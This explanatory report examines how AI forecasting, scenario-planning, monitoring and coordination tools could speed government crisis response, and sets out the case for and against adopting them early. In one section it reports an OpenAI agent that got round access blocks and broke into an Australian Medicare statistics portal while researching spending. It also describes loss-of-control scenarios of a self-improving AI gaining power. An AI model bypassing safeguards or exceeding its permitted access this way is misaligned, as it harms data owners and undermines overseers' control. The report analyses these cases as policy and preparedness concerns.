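# AI tools for government forecasting, decision-making and crisis response

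## How governments respond to a crisis, and where AI tools would fit

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast events, compare policies, watch for threats and coordinate emergency work, though they have adopted it more slowly than private companies. Some researchers want governments to use it much more, and soon, because a future emergency may be caused by AI itself and may move faster than cabinets and agencies are used to. Sceptics answer that governments are slow for reasons that software can't fix, or that the software would make a state dependent on companies it may later have to restrain. Much of the dispute is about what happens inside a government between the first sign of trouble and the first useful action, and which parts of that process AI tools could shorten.

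### The response cycle

The crisis response cycle has five steps: detect, assess, decide, authorise and act. Britain is a convenient example because its central manual is public. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) sets out who does what when a crisis reaches the national level. A country with a president has different offices but follows much the same order of work.

Detection starts with people whose job is to watch for signs of a crisis. In Britain, the National Security Watchkeepers monitor open sources around the clock, each department monitors the risks it owns, and local emergency services report upwards. Some response plans also set thresholds in advance, and central government is alerted when events cross them. Detection is usually delayed because the signs are faint or because somebody who has seen them has not passed them on.

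Officials and analysts assess the crisis. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, judges how serious the event is and whether one department can handle it. It asks departments for situation reports and merges them into a single briefing. The National Situation Centre adds data, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation adds intelligence assessments. When science matters to the response, an expert group called SAGE typically meets before ministers do. This work is hardest at the start, when accurate information is scarce and in high demand.

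The prime minister's office then decides whether to activate COBR, the crisis machinery named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet to agree the response. The manual includes a model timetable for the second day onwards. Staff hold a short meeting at hour zero, departments send in reports at hour one, and the briefing goes out at hour two. Senior officials meet at hour three. Departments report again at hour five, a second briefing goes out at hour six, and ministers meet at hour seven. This is only a template, and COBR can run day and night in the first phase of a crisis, but it suggests that the time goes into collecting information, checking it and preparing people to reach agreement.

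A decision also needs legal authority. Departmental lawyers check the proposed measures, Cabinet Office lawyers advise the committee, and the Attorney General gives a view on some questions. Existing law is enough for most crises. Where it is not, ministers can ask Parliament to pass a bill quickly. If there is no time for that, they can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, provided the measures are necessary, urgent and proportionate. No British government had used those powers when the current manual came out in April 2025.

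Finally, departments, police, health bodies, local councils and private operators take action, with the armed forces as a last resort. How long this takes depends on how quickly they can move people and equipment. In practice the steps overlap, and the cycle starts again whenever the situation changes.

A small real case shows how unevenly the time in a crisis response can be divided. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme. OpenAI's staff had asked it to research medical spending, and it found a way round the blocks it met. The dates below come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that a minister later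 tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
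| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces a taskforce | 97 |

The government's own part took 14 of the 97 days. Those 14 days are a poor guide to how quickly it would act in an emergency. The files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Officials would presumably have moved faster if they had thought lives were at stake. The first 83 days are more worrying, because nobody in Canberra knew about the breach and so nobody there could act on it. Better monitoring of the portal might have shortened that period. A faster briefing system would have made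 almost no difference to the total, because the time a tool saves overall depends on how much of the total its step takes up.

### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an emergency that AI systems cause or drive. British law counts an event as an emergency only if it causes or threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the Medicare breach falls well short of that threshold. AI crises could unfold at very different speeds, and the speed largely determines what a government can do.

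The slowest kind of crisis builds over months. Companies and agencies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose behaviour drifts from what anyone intended, with no single day when the alarm is obvious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this as the most likely course, with loss of control emerging gradually as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. British planners would call it a "rising tide" crisis, one with a lead time of days, weeks or months. Governments would have time to go through the response cycle many times, but the difficulty would be getting anyone to start it.

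A cyber campaign would unfold over days. Attackers using AI, or an AI system acting without instructions, might hit hospitals on Monday and payment systems on Wednesday. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, regards a major AI cyberattack on the country as inevitable (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*). A round of decisions every seven hours would be uncomfortably slow but not hopeless, because ministers could still meet several times during the attack, and hours saved on each round would add up.

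In the fastest scenario, an AI system improves itself and gains power within days or hours. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI could soon reach the point of improving itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Nobody knows how quickly such a system could then gain power, so "days or hours" is an assumption about a bad scenario, but the concern does not depend on an exact figure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It warns that containment may not work if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

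In that case, human decision-making may be too slow. A government that got its first good briefing after two hours and made its first ministerial decision after seven could be deciding about a situation that no longer existed. Only action that people had prepared or authorised beforehand could help. One form is the pre-agreed trigger, a threshold that, once crossed, releases money or starts action without a new decision. For example, an operator might have standing authority to disconnect a data centre when certain signs appear, without calling a minister first.

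Little of this preparation exists. Somani and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026) found a large literature on preventing loss of control and very little on what to do once it has begun. In October 2026 the British government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). American researchers had already been asking for such planning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the federal government to build up its ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive threats from AI, borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, named three capacities the government would need: awareness of emerging risks, policymaking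 that can adapt quickly, and readiness for incidents.

### Four families of tools

Proponents have four kinds of tools in mind, each for a different part of the cycle. Researchers have proposed various designs for them.

**Forecasting** tools help with assessment and sometimes detection. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, imagines the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, using systems that predict supply chain disruptions. These tools usually produce a probability forecast, which gives the chance that a precise event will happen by a precise date, such as "a 15 per cent chance that this port closes for more than a week before 1 March". People can later check such a forecast and can weigh it against the downsides of acting, which is harder to do with "a port closure is possible".

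A sensible forecaster starts with the base rate, which is the frequency of an event among similar past cases, then moves the estimate up or down to reflect the particulars. Suppose officials want to know whether a newly found flaw in hospital software will lead to a serious outage within a month. If 10 of the last 200 comparable flaws did (the figures are invented), the base rate is 5 per cent. The forecaster might go higher if attackers are already trading a method of exploiting the flaw.

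Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 per cent chance, about one in five of them will happen. Judging calibration therefore takes a long record of forecasts. Even a well-calibrated forecaster may not be useful. One who gave every flaw a 5 per cent chance could be well calibrated but would not help a hospital choose which flaw to repair first. AI crises present an extra difficulty because there have been so few that the base rate depends heavily on which past events are counted as similar.

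**Policy analysis** tools help with the deciding and authorising steps. Vaintrob describes, for example, using them to check quickly whether a proposed law or deal conflicts with existing statutes. In an emergency, lawyers might run a draft order through such a tool and get a list of likely conflicts in minutes, though they would still have to read the list and take responsibility for the result.

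**Threat monitoring** is a form of detection, and the British government has already used AI for it. Narayan told Parliament that in two pilot programmes, AI helped to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of software source code) across 18 departments. The count does not measure how many of the flaws were dangerous. Such work combines detection with prevention, since attackers cannot use a flaw once it is repaired.

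**Coordination support** helps governments act on decisions. After a COBR meeting, the secretariat has to send out the agreed actions very quickly, and departments have to carry them out and report back. A tool could keep the list of actions, send reminders when replies are late and flag conflicting orders. Commercial interest in emergency work is broad. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) surveyed the products on offer using a framework of 45 task areas, from preparedness to recovery. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, which also published Vaintrob's paper, describes more ambitious tools that would help governments or AI companies negotiate an agreement when time is short and each side has secrets to protect.

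In the fastest kind of AI crisis, these tools would have to provide nearly all their value beforehand, because events would move within hours and officials would meet too late for a better briefing to help much. Ministers persuaded by a forecast could set a trigger for action a year ahead, and lawyers could use a policy tool to help draft the standing authority to act.

### Where the positions part

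Some people argue that governments should adopt current AI now, because the skills, data and habits needed in a crisis take years to build. They worry about the adoption gap, which is how far the AI used in government lags behind the AI used by leading companies.

Others think the tools would not make governments much faster or wiser, because the constraints on governments are political will, law, incentives and the quality of their leaders.

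The third objection is that governments could come to depend on their AI suppliers. They would mostly rent frontier models, the most capable general AI models available, from the few companies that make them, and might then be unable to act against a supplier or do without it.

The camps are less separate than this makes them sound. The second and third objections are compatible, and plenty of sceptics could hold both. Vaintrob, who argues for adoption, grants that poor judgement and short-sighted incentives among decision-makers also shape how well a government responds, and lists weaker oversight of AI companies among the risks of relying on their products. What divides people is how much weight these things carry, and that depends on several more specific questions:

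- whether AI forecasts are accurate on the questions governments ask, which are often rare, vague or without precedent;
- whether officials who receive AI analysis and advice make better decisions, or merely quicker and more confident ones;
- whether AI monitoring would catch an AI emergency early enough to matter, given that much of the evidence sits inside companies;
- whether governments are slow for want of information or for want of political will;
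- how far procurement rules, security approval and staff clearances would delay the tools, whatever their merits;
- what the law requires of officials who use AI in emergency decisions;
- what happens to a government that has come to rely on a model when the company withdraws it, changes it or becomes the subject of the emergency.

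## The case for adopting AI tools before a crisis

The argument for early adoption comes mainly from Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for very capable AI. In March 2025 Forethought published a paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt on AI tools that could protect against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Vaintrob applied similar thinking to the US federal government a month later. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) then described three such tools in enough detail for someone to start building them. Put together, the argument has five premises:

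1. AI will bring problems that are faster and stranger than those governments are used to.
2. Some uses of AI help people to foresee such problems, agree on a response and carry it out.
3. People can make those uses arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
4. A few months could decide whether a protective use arrives before the danger it protects against.
5. Governments take years to adopt a new technology, so they have to start before the need is obvious.

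Each premise needs its own support, because a person could accept that AI will cause unfamiliar problems and still doubt that anyone can change when a useful tool arrives, or that a government would use it.

### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob expects AI to make events harder for governments to understand while also giving officials more administrative work, which will leave them less time for anything new. Meanwhile, companies may take important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise.

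AI could also help with these problems. Forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers could give people a clearer view of what is coming. Negotiation systems could find agreements that rival states or companies would miss, and monitoring systems could check that everyone kept to them. Other tools would each deal with one danger, for example by stopping someone from making a new pandemic virus or by automating AI safety research.

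Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Forethought does not expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. Extra effort might save a few weeks or months on a product with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years on one that investors have overlooked. Tools for national emergencies have few buyers, so the time saved on them would probably be closer to the longer estimate.

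The methods are fairly ordinary. Developers can collect data for a task that models do badly, such as records of decisions that turned out to be mistakes. They can publish a benchmark, a standard test that other developers can try to improve on. They can write scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. As AI does more of the research itself, whoever controls the computing power can direct more of it to protective uses. Some obstacles have little to do with the model, such as a clumsy interface or an institution that is not ready to use the product.

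Forethought cares about small gains because they could allow a remedy to arrive before the danger instead of after it. Cybersecurity offers a small-scale example. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which a model that anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from fixes that developers had written but users had not yet received. Users who received a fix before the corresponding attack would be safe from it, but others might not be.

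Speeding up work on a protective tool may only occasionally change whether it arrives before the danger. Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next three years, and extra work brings the tool forward from month 20 to month 17. The extra work changes which comes first only if the danger arrives in those three months, and the chance of that is 3 in 36, or about 8 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration, but raising the chance of being ready for a catastrophe by 8 percentage points could still justify a lot of spending.

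Even three months may be hard to gain. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) notes that companies might have built the same tool soon afterwards, that later automation might make today's work trivial to repeat, and that a new kind of model might make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought recommends choosing work that companies neglect, aiming at the near future because it is easier to predict, and favouring things that last, such as good datasets. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that anyone has brought forward an important tool by a given number of months.

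Getting a government to use a tool can also be harder than building it. A small group can build one without asking anyone's permission, but to adopt it a government has to train its staff, hire and vet new people, and adapt complicated systems that hold sensitive data, some of it not yet digitised. Vaintrob adds that officials take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it works. Finishing a tool three months early helps little if the agency then needs three years to install it, so the case for building tools early depends heavily on governments adopting them faster.

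Vaintrob also gives a political reason for adopting AI early. Groups that use AI well may become richer and lobby more effectively, and agencies that use it well may gradually take over work from those that do not. By Vaintrob's figures, the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. If civilian agencies cannot follow what companies are doing with AI, the government would struggle to oversee those companies, even if no emergency came.

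### Three designs

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a wide range of possible tools, including automatic briefings for decision-makers. The three under "strategic awareness" would be most useful to a government trying to foresee a crisis.

**Forecasting on request** would let a user type in a question about the future, much as they would type a search. The system would return estimates as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. It would work roughly as follows:

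1. *Make the question precise.* A minister might ask whether a cyberattack on hospitals will get worse. The system would suggest several versions that events can settle, such as "Will more than 20 hospitals cancel operations because of computer failures by Friday?", and the minister's staff could choose among them.
2. *Find reference classes.* These are groups of similar past cases, such as earlier attacks on hospitals, and they supply the base rates.
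3. *Estimate.* A model trained specially for forecasting would search for details of the present case, perhaps including the user's private data, and produce a probability.
4. *Explain.* The system would summarise its reasoning and warn the user where the precise question differs from what they wanted to know.

The first step could go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, hospitals might stop cancelling operations because they had gone back to paper records, while the attackers moved on to ambulance dispatch. An accurate forecast of cancellations would then mislead the minister about the attack. Forethought suggests building a separate tool to look for such mismatches.

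In February 2026, Forethought judged existing systems comparable to strong human forecasters but considered their calibration inconsistent. Models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data, which is a serious weakness in AI crises because they have few precedents. But forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Developers can train a system on the results, and the system can warn users about the kinds of question it has handled badly before.

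**Automated scenario planning** is meant to help ministers explore what would happen if the government did something else, which a probability does not show. People usually do this in workshops, which are slow and take up a lot of expert time. In Forethought's design, the user describes a situation and a proposed action, such as ordering every hospital to disconnect from a software supplier. The system fills in missing details, checks important choices with the user and identifies the main actors.

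The simulation then moves forward in time, step by step. AI models predict what the attackers, the hospitals and the supplier would each do, and another model, the "game master", determines what happens as a result. The system repeats this hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments determined it. The user can also try a different action.

Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and Forethought grants that the results may be no more than coherent stories. Bias in the referee's judgements is a particular worry because it would affect everything that follows, and running the simulation more often would not remove it. If the referee overestimates how quickly hospitals obey orders, it will do so in every run, and a finding that the order worked in 70 per cent of runs will be too high. Forethought proposes testing such systems on historical events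 and comparing them with expert forecasts of the near future, but accepts that neither would show conclusively that the simulations are accurate. In the meantime, the tool might still be useful for suggesting possibilities that officials had not thought of.

Simple AI tools for scenario planning already exist. *Deep Future* describes an AI agent that takes about 15 minutes to produce scenarios, warning signs and a list of the forces driving change, a job that its developer says would otherwise take days. But a foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's newsletter argued that the main value of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Decision-makers who received finished scenarios might lose the skill of imagining them, and might consider only the options on the list. A sympathetic reply suggested that the tools should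 help people do more scenario planning instead of handing them the result. The practitioner liked the intention but wondered whether busy organisations would spend the saved time on something else, which seems quite likely in a government department.

**Automated analysis of public sources** is meant to show what organisations are doing now. Intelligence analysts and investigative journalists already work this out from company accounts, public statements and past behaviour. Forethought's system would keep a database of such facts and of earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved. When a news story came in, an analysis engine would relate it to the database and draw new inferences, and a summariser would pick out the few points worth reading. If an AI company postponed a new model and blamed technical problems, an official might get a page listing three possible explanations,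 with the evidence for each.

Forethought's main doubt here is about private information. The facts are often best hidden in the situations where people most need this analysis, and organisations that know about the tool will choose more carefully what to reveal. For example, a system reading public sources would probably have found nothing about OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal before the company reported it. The other problem is false confidence, because it is easy to generate plausible theories about someone's motives and sometimes impossible to tell from public information which is correct. Forethought guesses that the tool would do more good than harm but is not confident.

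All three tools could help people with bad intentions and favour whoever can afford the most computing power. They also depend on trust, which Forethought hopes would come from a track record. This is perhaps the best reason to start before a crisis, since nobody can build a track record in the first week of an emergency. Someone inside the organisation must also be willing to stake their reputation on the tool, which is easier to ask of an official who has already seen it work.

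### Whether the gap is widening

Vaintrob expects the adoption gap to grow because the causes of slow adoption in government will mostly persist, while companies that profit from AI will gain money and experience that help them use the next generation of AI. In addition, if AI improves faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed time behind will fall further behind in capability. Vaintrob allows that the gap might not widen if progress stalls, adoption becomes a national priority, or the government takes more direct control of AI development.

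The mathematical claim is true on some measures of AI and false on others. Suppose a government always uses models 18 months older than the best available. The real lag must vary between agencies, but 18 months is plausible, since American agencies start preparing their budgets 18 months before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

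The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. An 18-month lag therefore means being 21 points behind, and the gap will be the same next year if that rate holds.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, developed the time horizon to measure the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability. Time horizons have grown exponentially. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since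 late 2024.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the government is *L* months behind, the best model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the government's model can. With *L* = 18 and *d* = 4.7, that is about 14 times. The ratio stays the same, but the difference in hours doubles every 4.7 months. The table below uses invented starting horizons.

| | Gap on the index | Best model's time horizon | Government model's time horizon | Gap in hours |
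|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 21 points | 14 hours | 1 hour | 13 |
| 4.7 months later | 21 points | 28 hours | 2 hours | 26 |
| 9.4 months later | 21 points | 56 hours | 4 hours | 52 |

Every column could describe the same pair of models. To study the pace of progress, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which turns repeated doubling into a nearly straight line. On that scale, the gap is constant again. The growing gap in hours is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about whether the government is worse off.

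Both scales are also unreliable guides to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Measurements of long horizons are also uncertain. In May 2026, METR regarded its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

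A government should worry about any task it needs done that the newest model can do and its own model cannot. If the newest model can find the flaw that attackers are exploiting and the government's model cannot, it does not help that the gap between their scores has been 21 points for years. However, a higher score does not guarantee more useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

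Even on the index, an 18-month lag has recently come to mean a larger gap. At the end of August 2026, the best score was about 20 points higher than the best score 18 months earlier. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and the gap reached 27 points. Scores rise in jumps, so some of that increase is due to timing. But the earlier trend pointed to a score of about 168 for that week, and if the faster pace lasts, the same lag will mean a larger gap than it used to.

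All this assumes that the time lag stays fixed, and the evidence for that is mixed. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 US federal agencies in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year and five times the number in 2023, though part of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or had not been deployed, and 11 small agencies had only 60 uses between them. The government advertised 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026. American agencies are clearly using more AI, but a count of uses does not show how old the models are or whether companies are moving further ahead. The claim that the gap is widening is therefore plausible but unproven. The case for acting early does not depend much on it, because even a constant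 gap would be reason enough to act if it included important tasks.

### Slow now, rushed later

Vaintrob's other main argument is that slow adoption may give way to a rush. Pressure to automate will probably keep building until a conspicuous failure or a suddenly interested administration sets one off. Agencies with little experience of AI would then have to choose products and connect them to sensitive systems very quickly. They would be tempted to cut back on testing and security, and they would have no time to develop their own tools.

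A government might rush to buy AI even just after AI had caused a disaster, if AI might also have prevented it. For example, if foreign hackers got into several ministries through flaws that an automated search would have found, ministers would be under great pressure to install one.

Late adopters would probably face worse conditions, too. Fewer companies might be making the best models by then, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. The models would also be more capable and do more on their own, so a badly tested one could do more damage. A department that started earlier could use AI for low-risk work first, find out where it fails and teach its staff to spot those failures.

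Vaintrob's account of how institutions behave under pressure is reasonable, but it relies more on reasoning than on past cases. The Brookings data offer some indirect evidence for it. Federal agencies reported 445 "high-impact" uses in 2025, where an AI system's output is the principal basis for an outcome. More than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. The agencies may have had safeguards that they did not report, but they were not in an emergency, and they seem unlikely to be more careful in one. The 85 per cent figure is also evidence against the idea that starting early naturally leads to good habits.

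Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with the risks, or lead them to want more automation than the government can safely provide. Vaintrob therefore rejects speeding up adoption across the board and prefers to judge each measure by how much usefulness and risk it adds. Safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they matter most. Critical services should have backup systems and people who can take over if the AI fails. Vaintrob also wants simpler procurement, and standby teams of experts in case agencies end up rushing to adopt AI anyway.

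### Whether the tools would speed up AI itself

Some people who worry about advanced AI object to developing and adopting these tools at all. They argue that if advanced AI is dangerous, anything that speeds its arrival leaves less time to prepare, including well-meant tools if they attract investment or improve the underlying technology.

In the appendices, Forethought answers that the effect depends on the tool. A negotiation system contributes little to AI research. It might speed AI up by adding to the general excitement and bringing in money, but it would also slow AI down by occupying talented people who might otherwise have worked on more powerful models. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Automating safety research is a harder case, because the same methods might help to automate other AI research. Forethought accepts that the lost time is a real loss in this case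 and says that people should weigh it against the benefit of having the tool sooner. Roughly, if a tool brings advanced AI forward by *s* months and each month of preparation is worth *v*, the tool's benefit has to exceed *s* × *v*.

The three designs for governments probably lie between negotiation and automated research. Scaffolding that helps an existing model find base rates should do little for AI in general. Training a model to forecast well could do more, since the model would have to get better at finding evidence and reasoning about it, which is useful for nearly everything. Vaintrob also lists risks from adoption itself. Heavy use by the US government would probably increase investment in AI, and other countries might see that use as a threat and hurry to automate in response.

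Forethought thinks that speeding up protective uses of AI is usually better than slowing down dangerous ones, though it does not rule out doing the latter. Speeding up meets less opposition, because almost everyone is happy to see a beneficial tool arrive sooner. It is also easier, because one developer can speed up a technology alone, whereas anyone trying to hold it back has to stop every developer, and others will step in if the rewards are large. These are good reasons to expect less resistance, but they do not show that a month gained for a forecasting tool is worth as much as a month's delay to a dangerous model. Someone who puts a very high value on delay could accept Forethought's way of weighing the downsides and still decide against many of the tools.

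## The case that the tools would not help, or would do harm

Some sceptics of early adoption think that governments already ignore much of the good information they receive, so better information would change little. Others expect officials to use the tools heavily and become weaker as a result.

### Why better information may change little

The case for expecting little change has four premises:

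1. When governments fail to respond in time, somebody has usually warned them already.
2. Leaders have too little time to take in the warnings they get.
3. A leader often risks more by acting on a warning that proves false than by waiting.
4. AI tools would improve the warnings but leave leaders' time and incentives as they are.

If all four hold, a government would respond to an AI crisis about as slowly with the tools as without them.

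The best-known support for the first premise comes from the study of military intelligence. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) blamed major failures of warning mainly on the psychology of leaders, and much less on analysts who had missed the relevant data. Leaders often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it. Betts doubted that any reorganisation would cure this, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms made after one failure tend to decay. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, and AI could write the opposing case in minutes, but somebody senior would still have to find time to listen.

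Betts studied failures, so his work cannot show how many disasters governments avoided by listening to warnings. Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the analysts will seem to have been wrong.

Even junior staff have too little time to read. Betts briefly held a low-level post on the US National Security Council staff and never had time to read all the relevant intelligence. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes a similar problem in Whitehall. The former adviser asked dozens of policy officials about large forecasting reports, and most laughed and said they had no time for them. A raw percentage in a paper for a minister would probably not get through clearance, because the minister's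 private office or a senior official would send it back as too technical. AI can shorten a report, but it also makes reports quicker to produce. If every department can generate a set of scenarios in a quarter of an hour, ministers will receive many more of them and have no more time to read them.

Many forecasts also answer questions that nobody in government asked. The essayist found that senior officials often did not know which risks to look at, and that forecasters spent weeks on the exact wording of a question without finding out what the officials had to decide. People building AI forecasting tools told the essayist that their users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities. A highly ranked forecaster complains in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that people ask how forecasting could improve decisions, when they should start with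 a problem and look for whatever solves it.

The essay is one practitioner's account, and its author has a stake in the argument, having struggled to raise money for training officials while funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research. The author also still believes in forecasting and is criticizing how people use it.

### False alarms and blame

Leaders who dismiss warnings can be acting reasonably. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war, and the researcher denied it. "I was only wrong twice," the researcher reputedly said. At one denial a year, the researcher would have been right about 96 per cent of the time, but the two errors were presumably the two world wars.

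Warnings of rare events are mostly false, even when they come from a good system. Suppose an AI monitor catches 95 per cent of major attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of quiet days. If a major attack begins once in 1,000 days, officials will get about ten false alarms for every real one. (These figures are invented.) After the first few false alarms, officials may well stop responding to the warnings.

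A false alarm can also discredit the person who believed it. In 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, General Elazar, had believed the May alarm and lost credibility with the intelligence officers who had disagreed. According to Betts, Elazar therefore could not persuade colleagues in October, when he was right.

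Blame can make waiting sensible for a minister even when it is bad for the country. Suppose disconnecting a group of hospitals from a software supplier would cost £20 million and, if an attack is coming, prevent £400 million of harm. The country gains on average from disconnecting them if the chance of an attack is above 20/400, or 5 per cent.

The minister may instead be weighing the blame that each choice could bring. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *b* the blame for a shutdown that turns out to be pointless and *m* the blame for failing to stop an attack. The minister's expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *b* for acting and *p* × *m* for waiting, so acting is safer for the minister only when *p* is above *b*/(*b* + *m*). If missing an attack brings three times as much blame as a pointless shutdown, the threshold is 25 per cent. At a forecast of 15 per cent, the minister would then expect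 less blame for waiting, even though disconnecting the hospitals would be better for the country. A more accurate forecast would not help if it stayed near 15 per cent.

### Whether voters reward preparation

Elections may give politicians a similar reason to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with county-level results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

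Spending on preparedness still saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The estimate rose to about $15 once they added later years and allowed for interest and wear. These are averages, and further projects would probably return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

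Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. A politician who pays for an AI forecasting system should be even less likely to get credit, because no household receives anything from it and most people will never hear of it.

More recent research casts doubt on the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes without asking people what they wanted. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When asked to choose, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most also wanted more spent on prevention even if it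 meant higher taxes.

People can favour prevention in a survey without giving anything up, and the sample was not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suspect that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it, but rarely hear about it because relief follows a newsworthy disaster and prevention does not. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence of this. In the 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact publicised its work preparing selected communities for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did better in those communities in 2000 than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other causes.

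Politicians' beliefs about voters may matter more than what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly thought that their constituents cared more about relief than preparation. Legislators who believe this will underspend on preparation whether or not it is true. The third premise therefore still holds in a modified form, but this form gives the other side some support because better information could correct a mistaken belief about voters, although an opinion poll would do so more cheaply than an AI system.

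### What proponents can reply

The fourth premise looks the weakest, because some of the tools do more than provide information. The British pilot programmes that helped repair flaws in government software did not need a minister to read a forecast first. A pre-agreed trigger also avoids part of the problem, because people make the decision in advance, when they have time to think.

Forecasts may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. The Swift Centre's director thinks a probability is most valuable when it reveals a disagreement that words like "likely" and "could" tend to hide, such as two people in the same room being 40 percentage points apart. An analyst who commented on *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* found that experienced clients cared little about the published numbers and much more about being able to question the forecaster about assumptions. An AI system could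 answer such questions for any official at any hour. The same analyst added that some expensive forecasts exist mostly to give cover for a decision already made, and an AI system could be used for that too.

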